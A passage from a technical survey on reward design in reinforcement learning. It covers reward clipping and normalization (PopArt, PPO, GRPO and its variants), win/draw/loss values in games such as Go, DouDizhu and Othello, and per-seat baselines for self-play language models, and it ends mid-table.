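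Sum-of-squares scoring has since become common in this research. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) uses it for draws, and *DipLLM* (2025) uses it to evaluate an agent built on a language model. Seven identical players average 1/7, or 14.3 per cent, under this rule. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) points out that both common systems keep the game zero-sum. It discusses ending the game after a fixed number of turns and rewarding each player with, for example, the square root of its centres. Two players with 4 centres each would then score 2 points apiece, but if one captured all 8, it would score 2.83 and the other 0. Fighting for all 8 would be worthwhile only with a chance of winning above about 71 per cent, which fits the paper's expectation that players would fight much less.

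Even when the rewards add up to a constant, the minimax guarantee doesn't extend to three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains why by starting with any two-player game, however cooperative, and adding a third player who makes no decisions and receives the negative of the other two players' total. The new game is zero-sum, but the first two players face the same choices as before. Knowing that a three-player game is zero-sum therefore doesn't tell us whether any two of its players are opponents.

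Alliances are the practical problem. Suppose each of three players secretly names another. If two name each other, they get ½ each and the third gets 0. Otherwise, everyone gets ⅓. The total is always 1, but no player can guarantee more than 0, because the other two can always name each other. Any pair naming each other is an equilibrium, so a player who follows one equilibrium while the others follow another may get ½, ⅓ or 0.

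*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) gives the lemonade-stand game as another example. Players choose places around a circular island, and each wants to be far from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but players who each work out a different one are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. But in a two-player zero-sum game, if the players compute equilibria separately, their strategies always form an equilibrium together.

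Some games with many players are easier to solve. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, studied games in which each player plays several two-player games at once, using the same strategy in all of them, and all players' payoffs add up to zero. Linear programming finds an equilibrium of these games efficiently. But different equilibria can give a player different payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy need not guarantee a player the best worst-case payoff.

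Programs can still play such games well. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small poker game, an exact equilibrium strategy beat a variety of programs students had submitted for a class project. A different group of opponents, or two players working together, could have beaten the same strategy. To separate this problem from Diplomacy's enormous number of possible moves, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* also uses a version with only France and Austria, where the two-player guarantee applies again.

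## Experiments on reward scale, clipping and normalization

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to play 49 Atari games, using the same settings for each. Score scales vary widely between the games. A point in Pong adds 1 to the score, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600, so a learning rate that suits one game works poorly for the other. Mnih's team therefore clipped both the rewards and the temporal-difference errors to the range from −1 to +1.

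Clipping let one learning rate work for all the games, but it also changed the agent's goal. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that an agent with clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost gives it the same reward as eating a pellet. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that this did little harm because, in many Atari games, collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, is a good way to get a high score.

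In board games, clipping rewards to [−1, 1] leaves +1/0/−1 for a win, draw and loss unchanged, but it turns 3/1/0 into 1/1/0. The draw value, measured on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, rises from ⅓ to 1, so the program no longer has any reason to prefer a win to a draw.

### PopArt

PopArt, a method by van Hasselt and colleagues, keeps the true rewards but rescales the targets (the numbers towards which the network adjusts its value estimates) to a manageable size. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network's output g towards (target − μ)/σ. The value estimate is then σg + μ.

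The difficulty is that μ and σ keep changing, and each change would shift the estimates for every state, including those that were already right. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and the constant b of the network's last layer whenever it replaces μ and σ with new values μ′ and σ′:

w′ = (σ/σ′)w, b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and the network outputs 0.5 for some state. If large rewards then move the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 10, the adjusted layer outputs −0.45, and the value estimate is still 10 × (−0.45) + 5 = 0.5. The network learns from the new target only after this correction. If each new target enters the running averages with weight β, no normalized target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size. At β = 0.0001 the limit is about 100, however large the reward, which prevents the sudden, huge errors that made the two-weight network explode.

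A small test shows why both steps matter. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to read binary numbers up to 1,023, but once in every 1,000 examples they gave it 65,535. Without normalization, the network needed such a low learning rate to remain stable on the large number that it barely learned the others. Rescaling alone allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but made the estimates for small numbers less accurate after each large target. PopArt used the higher rate without this loss of accuracy.

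They then ran Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. Across 95 per cent of the games, the typical update size varied by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, which explains why Mnih's group had needed clipping. The factor was nearly 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with PopArt.

The scores were more mixed. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, but on the other 25, training on clipped rewards led to a higher true score than training on the true rewards. The median difference in score, measured relative to human play, was only +0.4 per cent, while the mean was +34 per cent, so a few games account for most of the gain. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level,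 but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

PopArt had a clearer advantage when one agent had to learn all 57 games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent with PopArt reached a median of 110 per cent of human performance with clipped rewards and 101 per cent with raw ones. Without PopArt, it barely reached 60 per cent with clipped rewards and stayed near 0 with raw ones. PopArt also gives each game its own value output, which makes the network slightly larger, so the experiment included an agent with separate outputs but no normalization. This comparison confirmed that the gain came from the normalization.

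### Reward scale in policy-gradient code

Researchers working with simulated robots had meanwhile used a cruder remedy, multiplying all rewards by 0.1. They did this mainly with DDPG, an algorithm that learns the value of continuous actions, such as motor torques, and trains a policy to choose the actions with the highest estimated value. Two earlier papers had reported that 0.1 was the best factor for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found much higher returns without scaling.

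In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied the reward by a range of factors, with five runs for each. The factor often had a large effect, but none was best everywhere. In one HalfCheetah example, DDPG failed to learn with factors below 0.01. Adding layer normalization, which standardizes the signals inside the network, changed which factors worked, so they suspect that the sensitivity comes from the network and its training method rather than the task.

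PPO's standard code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. It doesn't subtract the mean, which could change the best policy when episodes end. The code then clips the result, usually at 5 or 10 in either direction. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested all 16 on/off combinations of four such details: reward scaling, a limit on changes to the value estimates, a special way of setting the initial weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. For each combination, they used the best of several learning rates and trained five agents, on a simulated humanoid and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker.

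The highest returns required reward scaling, the special initial weights and the falling learning rate. Further experiments compared PPO with TRPO, an older algorithm that limits policy changes in a different way. Implementation details such as reward scaling affected performance more than the choice between the two algorithms, although researchers had attributed PPO's better performance to its new update rule.

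The code's scaling and clipping can also change the draw value in a game. Suppose an agent makes 100 moves per game, receives 3/1/0 at the end, and wins, draws and loses equally often. If the running sum restarts with each game, it is 0 on at least 99 of the 100 moves, and its standard deviation is about 0.18. Dividing the rewards by this turns 3 and 1 into 16.5 and 5.5. Clipping at 10 then leaves 10, 5.5 and 0, so the draw value rises from ⅓ to 0.55. Clipping at 5 leaves 5, 5 and 0, so a draw is again as good as a win. With +1/0/−1, clipping shrinks the win and loss rewards equally, so the draw value stays at ½.

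The largest study of such choices is *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which covered 250,000 trained agents, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. Normalizing the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and the humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant (a four-legged robot), but it significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The study's only explanation is a guess that normalization changes how fast the value function learns. It recommends testing value normalization on each task. Normalizing the advantages within each small batch of data made little difference on any task.

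### Squashing values, and DreamerV3

Another way to handle large rewards is to compress the values. In 2018 Tobias Pohlen and colleagues had an agent learn h(Q) in place of Q, where h grows roughly like a square root. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this approach had overtaken PopArt as the usual method for unclipped Atari rewards.

Squashing keeps the order of values but can change an agent's choices when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the function h(x) = √(x + 1) − 1, for positive x, turns a reward of 3 into 1 and a reward of 8 into 2. An even chance of 8 or 0 averages 1 after squashing, the same as a guaranteed 3, although its true average is 4. An agent that learns the average of squashed values is therefore risk-averse. In a game with draws, this would have the same effect as raising the value of a draw.

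DreamerV3 avoids this problem. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced it, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2025. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. Its value network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, spaced exponentially to cover both tiny and huge ones. It then takes the average in the original units, so the even chance of 8 or nothing is worth 4 again. Because the network learns probabilities, the size of its updates doesn't grow with the size of the returns.

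When training its policy, DreamerV3 divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, unless that gap is below 1. Using percentiles limits the influence of a few extreme returns on the scale, and the threshold of 1 keeps the agent from magnifying tiny differences when it has found almost no reward. The division also keeps the entropy bonus, whose weight is fixed, at a similar strength across tasks. DreamerV3 used the same settings on all its benchmarks, which included 2D and 3D worlds and both discrete and continuous actions. Mnih's group had clipped rewards with the same aim of using one group of settings across tasks.

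### Subtracting the average reward

Rewards that average far from zero can also slow learning. *Return-based Scaling* describes an Atari game with a large penalty at every step. In that game, a network whose estimates start near zero can need 500 million frames to get its average estimate right.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, deal with this by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. In a task that never ends, a state's value is approximately

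average reward/(1 − γ) + the state's own advantage or disadvantage.

The first part is the same for every state and doesn't affect any decision, but it can be much larger than the second. In the paper's example, a loop of three states gives a reward of 3 once per round, or 1 per step on average. At γ = 0.99, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centring, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, and raising γ further hardly changes them.

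One experiment compared Q-learning with and without reward centring on a queue, where the agent accepts or rejects jobs that give different rewards, with 50 runs per setting. At γ = 0.999, the learned values had a typical size of 1,434 without centring and 0.51 with it. Standard Q-learning got worse as γ approached 1, while the centred version didn't. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged because the task never ends, but standard Q-learning behaved very differently with each shift, while centred Q-learning behaved almost the same. Other tasks, some with neural networks, gave similar results.

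Naik and colleagues warn against using reward centring on tasks that end. If the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, centring turns every reward into 0, so all policies get the same return. In a game, centring could make a draw score higher than a win. A program that wins every game in 100 moves earns an average of 0.01 per move. Subtracting that from each move gives a win in 200 moves a return of 1 − 2 = −1, which is a lower return than an immediate draw.

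### Groups of answers

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. PPO would need a second large network to estimate values, which is expensive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is

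(its reward − the group's mean)/(the group's standard deviation).

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. The same method could train a game program that plays several games from one position. With rewards of +1/0/−1, groups of eight give these advantages:

| Group | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 7 losses | +2.65 | | −0.38 |
| 1 win, 7 draws | +2.65 | −0.38 | |
| 1 draw, 7 losses | | +2.65 | −0.38 |
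| 1 win, 3 draws, 4 losses | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |

In the first row the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the win gets 1.75/0.66, or about 2.65. In the second row the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the win gets 0.875/0.33, which is also about 2.65. Normalization has removed the gap between drawing and losing. A lone draw among losses also gets as much as a lone win. The draw falls between a win and a loss only when the group contains all three results.

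*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference in reward, so the better result gets +1 and the worse −1. Suppose a program chooses between a certain draw and a gamble that wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. At 3/1/0 the gamble is better, with an average reward of 1.2 against 1. But in a group with one of each, the draw scores higher 60 per cent of the time, so training favours the draw. The gamble would have to win more than half the time for training to favour it, whatever rewards the designer picks, as long as a win is worth more than a draw and a draw more than a loss. In very large groups the standard deviation hardly varies from group to group, so training again values a draw as the designer intended.

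Experiments confirm that dividing by the standard deviation can change what a model learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* calculated the probabilities that training would settle on when the reward includes a bonus for varied answers. The division moved these probabilities by up to 0.19. Trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the calculated values in groups of four and eight.

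### Removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified two biases in GRPO, one of which comes from the standard deviation of each group's rewards. It is small when nearly all answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. The older practice of normalizing over a whole batch of questions avoids this bias because it divides everything by the same number.

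In GRPO, contested questions have more influence than almost decided ones with or without division by the standard deviation, but the division narrows the gap. For a group of eight answers, the sizes of the advantages add up to 8 when the group is split 4–4 and 5.3 when it is split 7–1. Without the division, the totals are 4 and 1.75. These figures don't support the stronger claim in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, that GRPO gives most weight to almost decided questions and very little to contested ones.

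*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) states the effect precisely for rewards of 1 and 0. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, training without the division raises p, while training with it in large groups raises 2 arcsin √p, which is steepest near 0 and 1. Going from 1 to 2 per cent on a hard question adds 0.083 to this function, while going from 50 to 51 per cent on an easier one adds 0.020. If the model can't improve on both questions at once, training with the division would therefore accept a loss of up to four percentage points on the easier question to gain one on the hard question. If the model can get every question right, both objectives have the same optimum.

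The other bias arises because GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

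Their fix, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods at first. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped rising, while Dr. GRPO limited their length, especially for wrong answers, at similar accuracy. This is good evidence against the common view that longer answers show deeper reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because the comparison removed both divisions at once and removing the length division alone could explain the result.

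The remaining method subtracts the group's mean reward as a baseline, which is close to an old method. A baseline shouldn't depend on the action taken, but the group's mean includes the answer's own reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this is harmless. Using the mean reward of the other answers instead multiplies every advantage by the same factor (8/7 in groups of eight), and adjusting the learning rate can offset that.

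A model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time fails all eight attempts in 66 per cent of groups. DAPO, a later method, discards these groups. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the estimated advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it. If the model gets a question right 95 per cent of the time, a correct answer has a true advantage of 0.05, but its estimated advantage without the division averages 0.145 in the remaining groups of eight. Counting the discarded groups as zeros brings the average to 0.044, which is 7/8 of the true value. The bias therefore matters for any method that relies on the size of the advantage in a single group,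 but much less for the average update.

### Learning only from successes or only from failures

Subtracting the mean reward gives some answers positive advantages and others negative ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the effects of each separately by training some models only to repeat correct answers and others only to avoid wrong ones. It measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training only to repeat correct answers improved Pass@1 but made the answers more alike, which lowered Pass@k for large k. Training only to avoid wrong answers improved Pass@k across the whole range of k.

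This fits Chung and colleagues' finding that positive rewards can make a policy commit to an early choice. Rewarding one correct solution takes probability away from every other solution, including correct ones. Penalizing a wrong solution spreads its probability over the alternatives, mostly those the model already thought likely. That works well for a language model that already learned a lot of mathematics before this training. A chess program that starts from random play has no such knowledge, so penalizing one losing move leaves it with about thirty others and no basis for choosing among them.

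*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses help training much more than random wrong answers do. Its method trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Win, draw and loss for answers

A model that can say "I don't know" has three possible results, which correspond to a win, a draw and a loss. *TruthRL* (2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a two-level reward that treats uncertainty as an error. On a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, abstaining is worth ½ under the first reward and 0 under the second. The first reward therefore favors answering only when the chance of being right is above one half, while the second favors always guessing.

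During training with the three-level reward, the model abstained steadily more often on one group of questions and less often on another, so it didn't learn to refuse everything.

TruthRL used GRPO, so the table of advantages applies here too. On a question where seven attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets +2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. This quickly pushes the model towards admitting ignorance on questions it can't answer. Because of the normalization, changing the reward values may also have less effect than a designer expects. A penalty of −3 for a wrong answer should raise the break-even chance of being correct to 75 per cent, but in groups of two attempts it would stay at 50 per cent.

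### How far a result carries over

Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network design and got average final returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. They also ran one implementation ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups' average learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), even though it was due to chance. Many experiments on reward scale use five or fewer runs per setting.

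Tests of reward scale have a further problem, because changing the scale has partly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Henderson and colleagues varied one setting at a time and left the rest at their defaults, so factors below 0.01 may have failed only because the learning rate suited larger rewards. Engstrom and colleagues chose a new learning rate for every combination, so their result is stronger evidence that reward scaling itself helps. But that result covers only two simulated robots and one codebase. On one of those robots, Walker2d, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* found that normalizing value targets, a closely related step, hurt performance.

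The HalfCheetah result was enough to refute the factor of 0.1 as a general rule, but establishing a general rule takes more than one ablation. The changes to the draw value, however, follow from arithmetic, so they happen on any task where the code clips or normalizes in that way. A designer can check for them before training by passing a win, a draw and a loss through the code and looking at the outputs.

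## Experiments on rewards in games

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) tested a folk belief among Go programmers that training a program on the final score doesn't work. Such training should do no harm, because in a game without chance, such as Go, a player who always gets the best possible score also wins whenever a win is possible. The program would also learn more from each game than it would from a bare win or loss.

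### Training on points

Leela Zero Score is based on Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that learns in the same way as DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela Zero plays against itself, choosing moves with a tree search guided by a neural network. The network then learns to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. In Leela Zero Score, the network learned to predict the final difference in points instead of the winner. It was compared with SAI, which was trained on wins and losses with the same pipeline. Both programs played on a 9×9 board.

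Leela Zero Score played about 1.4 million games against itself and learned sensible Go, but it stopped improving early. A larger network, introduced after 900,000 games, made no real difference over the next 400,000. To measure the program's strength, the team ran 207 matches of 20 games between its networks and a panel of 32 SAI networks of different strengths. They converted the results into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point gap means the stronger player has ten-to-one odds of winning. After the first 200,000 training games, Leela Zero Score improved roughly in parallel with SAI but stayed about 1,500 points behind.

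According to the Elo formula, a program that far behind wins about one game in 5,600. Matches of 20 games are too short to measure such a low win rate, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap is clearly very large. A strong amateur who studied the program's play found that it couldn't give up points to improve its chances of winning. It also lost games it was narrowly winning.

Pasqualini and colleagues offer an explanation in a later version of the paper, starting from games with chance. There, the policy that wins most often avoids uncertainty when it is ahead and seeks it when it is behind. Suppose the final margin follows a bell curve, and each move leads to a different average and spread:

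| Situation | Move | Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Quiet | −5 | 3 | 5% |
| Behind | Wild | −7 | 10 | 24% |
| Ahead | Quiet | +3 | 2 | 93% |
| Ahead | Wild | +5 | 10 | 69% |

A program that maximises its average score plays the safe move when behind and the risky one when ahead, which is wrong in both cases. Go has no element of chance, but a program that can't calculate to the end of the game can't determine the result. Pasqualini and colleagues propose that an unclear position therefore affects the program much as chance would. They checked this idea on AlphaZero-like software with the help of a human expert.

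The explanation accounts for the lost wins better than for the early stall. The experiment also changed more than the reward. Leela Zero Score used different rules of thumb for passing and never resigned. The two networks had different outputs, since SAI's predicts how the chance of winning would vary with bonus points. The experiment is good evidence that training directly on the score worked badly in this set-up, but the reward may not be responsible for all 1,500 points.

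Daochen Zha and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reward with DouZero, a program they published in 2021. It plays DouDizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, faces two others who work together. Every bomb, such as four cards of the same rank, doubles the points at stake. Zha's team trained one version of the program on winning and another on points. Each version did slightly better on the measure it was trained for, and they differed most in how they used bombs. The version trained on winning played them aggressively, even in games it was going to lose, while the version trained on points was cautious.

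Both habits follow from the rewards. Suppose a bomb raises a player's chance of winning from 20 to 25 per cent. A player who cares only about winning should use it. But the bomb also doubles the stake from one point to two, so the player's average score is −0.6 without it and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 with it. A player who cares about points should therefore not use it.

Training on points did far less damage in DouDizhu than in Go. One likely reason is that the smallest win in DouDizhu scores +1 and the smallest loss −1, a gap of 2 points, the same as between a win worth 1 and a win worth 3. In Go, a narrow win may be only a point or two better than a narrow loss, while margins can reach dozens of points, so a program trained on the score has little incentive to turn a narrow loss into a narrow win.

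### Ranking outcomes

A designer who wants a program mainly to win, and secondarily to win well, usually has to decide how much weight to give the second goal. KataGo's designer does this with a hand-tuned curve. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues tried to avoid this decision in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020). Their method needs only a ranking of outcomes, for example that a fast win beats a slow win, any win beats a draw, and a slow loss beats a fast one.

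After each game, the program compares the outcome with those of recent training games. If the outcome is better than a fraction f of them, the reward is 2f − 1. A win in 20 moves may earn a high reward early in training, when few games end so well, and a mediocre one later. The network predicts the probabilities of a win, draw and loss and the number of moves left, rather than the reward, because the reward for a given outcome keeps changing. The program converts these predictions into a value using the latest ranking.

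Schmidt's team tested the method on the opposition game, a miniature chess endgame. Each side has only a king, on a 3-by-9 board, and wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far side. A game undecided after 180 moves, counting both sides, is a draw. The program played 25 games per round of training and ranked outcomes against those of the last five rounds. After every round it played 18 games against a perfect opponent, scored on both result and speed.

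With rewards of +1/0/−1, the program got stuck for a while making moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win until time ran out. Even at the end of training, it didn't delay defeat as long as possible in lost positions. With a reward that shrank steadily with the length of the game, it quickly learned to play perfectly. The ranking method started slowly, because at first it had no past games to compare with and moved at random, but it then learned to play perfectly in a comparable time.

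These comparisons isolate the reward fairly well because all the programs shared one training set-up, and the two fixed rewards each ran with both kinds of network output. The test was less fair because it used the same formula as the hand-tuned reward, while the program trained on +1/0/−1 got no extra reward for winning quickly. That program's timeouts were still real failures, since they turned won games into draws.

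With the ranking method, a draw still has a value, but recent games determine it instead of the designer. Suppose the first player wins two thirds of the games and loses the rest, with hardly any draws. A draw beats only the losses, so its f is ⅓. The average f is ⅙ for a loss and ⅔ for a win, so the draw is a third of the way from the average loss to the average win. For the second player, it is two thirds of the way. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, the two draw values add up to 1, so the game stays constant-sum.

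The ranking can also encourage reckless play. The slowest win beats only the losses and draws, so its f is also about ⅓. A program would give up that certain win for a gamble between the fastest win and the fastest loss if its chance of winning were more than a third. Schmidt and colleagues therefore tested a version with a bonus for winning. It treats each game as half of a match in which the players swap sides, and a player who wins the match only on speed gets half a point instead of a full one. In the example, this raises the break-even chance from 33 to 56 per cent. The program with the bonus learned faster at first but then took some time to get past a plateau. Someone also has to choose the size of the bonus, which brings back the trade-off that the ranking was meant to avoid.

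### A baseline for each seat

A designer can also keep the rewards at +1/0/−1 and change what the algorithm subtracts from them. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays both sides of three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation. The team uses the games to try to improve the model's general reasoning, which they measure on mathematics and science questions.

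The model learns by policy gradient, so a baseline would reduce the noise in its updates. The average return over all games does not help as a baseline, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the average over both seats is always 0. But the seats are rarely equal. If the first player wins 80 per cent of the games and loses the rest, the average return is 0.6 in the first seat and −0.6 in the second. Without a baseline, most moves in the first seat become more likely and most moves in the second seat become less likely, whether or not they were good.

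SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average b for each game and seat. After a game with return R, it updates the average and computes the advantage:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R, advantage = R − b,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. In the example, once b has settled, the advantages are:

| Seat | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Second | +1.6 | −0.4 |

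An expected win now has little effect and an upset has a large one. The variance of the numbers used in the updates falls from 1 to 0.64, and would fall further in a more one-sided game.

Liu and colleagues found that after 200 steps of training without these baselines, the model began to abandon the reasoning it writes before each move. It eventually left the reasoning empty, which destroyed the benefit for other tasks. This may have happened because the reward depends only on the result of the game and so does not stop noisy updates from damaging the reasoning, but Liu and colleagues showed only that the baselines prevent the loss.

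A table of running averages works for three games that the model plays constantly, but it adjusts too slowly when there are many games and each is played rarely. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new games inside fixed templates. This produced 29 families with 336 variants, and training visits most variants only a few times. If a variant's average starts at 0 and each result moves it 5 per cent of the way towards that result, then after three visits it has moved only 14 per cent of the way to its true value.

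GameSmith's own baseline, CRAB, combines two estimates. The first is ȳ, the average return of the other K games that the current batch contains from the same game and seat. The second is m, a prediction from the game's rules, its size and the seat, fitted to all earlier batches. CRAB weights them as

b = (K·ȳ + κ·m)/(K + κ).

In the main experiments the model plays each sampled game five times, so K is normally 4. κ is also 4, which gives both estimates equal weight. If the other four games were three wins and a loss, ȳ is 0.5. If m is 0.2, the baseline is 0.35, so a win counts as +0.65 and a loss as −1.35. CRAB also subtracts a rough value for the current position, calculated with a fixed formula. A baseline must not depend on the move the model chose, and neither of these parts does.

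Li and colleagues compared CRAB with SPIRAL's baseline on the same games, from the same starting models and with the same token budget. The figures are average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Before self-play | SPIRAL's baseline | CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

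CRAB did better with all four models, although the half-point difference for GLM-4 could easily be noise. SPIRAL's baseline was also unstable on this many games, and scores usually peaked within 40 steps and then fell well below the starting point. The comparison holds the reward fixed, so it isolates the effect of the baseline as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of sharing information between games from that of the position values, since CRAB has both. GameSmith's larger advantage over the full SPIRAL pipeline, 1.6 to 5.9 points, is weaker evidence about baselines because the games and the starting models differ too.

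### When most games end in a draw

GameSmith gives both players 0 for a draw and treats it like any other result. This causes little trouble because draws are rare in its games. In a game that usually ends in a draw, a program trained this way would learn very slowly.

When neither seat has an advantage, the baseline is close to 0, so a draw has an advantage of about 0 and the program learns almost entirely from decisive games. Suppose a certain move wins 60 per cent of decisive games and loses the other 40 per cent. If there are no draws, its average return is 0.2, and about 96 games are enough to put the measured average two standard errors above zero. If 95 per cent of games are draws, the average return is only 0.01, and the program needs about 2,000 games even though the results vary less. The number of games needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of decisive games.

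Playing several games from the same start doesn't help much. When 95 per cent of games are draws, all five games in a group are drawn 77 per cent of the time, and the program learns nothing from those groups.

A program like AlphaZero has the same problem with its value network. If 95 per cent of games are draws, a network that predicts 0 for every position has a mean squared error of only 0.05, compared with 1 when there are no draws. Learning which positions are slightly better can therefore reduce the error very little. The search then works with almost equal values for all positions and mostly selects the moves to which the policy already gives a high probability.

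Choosing different rewards for wins, draws and losses doesn't fix this. Larger rewards bring proportionally more noise. If both players receive −0.5 for a draw and every game is drawn, the baseline soon reaches −0.5 and the advantage is 0 again. The penalty does change the players' incentives while some games are still decisive, but it also means the game is no longer constant-sum.

The reward signal can disappear as a model improves. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always leads to a draw, so a model that trains on that game, as SPIRAL's does, has less to learn from as it gets better. Mixing in other games keeps some results decisive, as with Kuhn poker, where one player always wins the pot.

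Draws in the opposition game had a different cause. Perfect play from every starting position leads to a win for one side, and the program drew only because its reward did not favor faster wins. A small reward for speed can prevent that kind of draw, but it does not help when neither side can win.

### Adding hints to the final result

Even a decisive game gives the learner only one reward for dozens of moves. Three experiments from 2026 provided more information along the way, two of them without changing the final reward.

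*Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero* (Boeckx and Neyt, 2026) describes experiments in Othello. The potential Φ combined seven rules of thumb, including the number of discs, the number of legal moves and control of the corners. In one version, the search added 0.15 times the change in potential on the last move to the value of each new position it examined. In another, the network was also trained to predict Φ. A third version did both. The network's value target was always the result of the game, and the team turned these additions off for testing. They counted the training rounds each program needed to win 75 per cent of its games against Edax, a strong Othello engine, at level 30.

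Changing only the search gave slightly worse results than ordinary AlphaZero. Adding only the extra prediction task helped a little, though not always. Only the two changes together were consistently faster, and their lead shrank as the search examined more positions per move. Boeckx and Neyt suggest that a deeper search finds good strategies without these changes.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't really cover this use of it. The search adds only the last move's change in potential to an unshaped value, so the potentials don't cancel and the search is biased towards positions with a high potential. That might explain why this version did worse on its own.

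Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, chose two games for which a solver can identify the best moves, so they could check every move instead of only counting wins. One was Connect Four. The other was Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. They compared ordinary AlphaZero, which learns from the final result and its own search, with a version whose network also trained on the solver's best moves. The table covers 60 self-play games per row and program, and its first and third columns of figures give the share of optimal moves:

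| Game | Result only | Games without a mistake | With solver's moves | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 0 | 95% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

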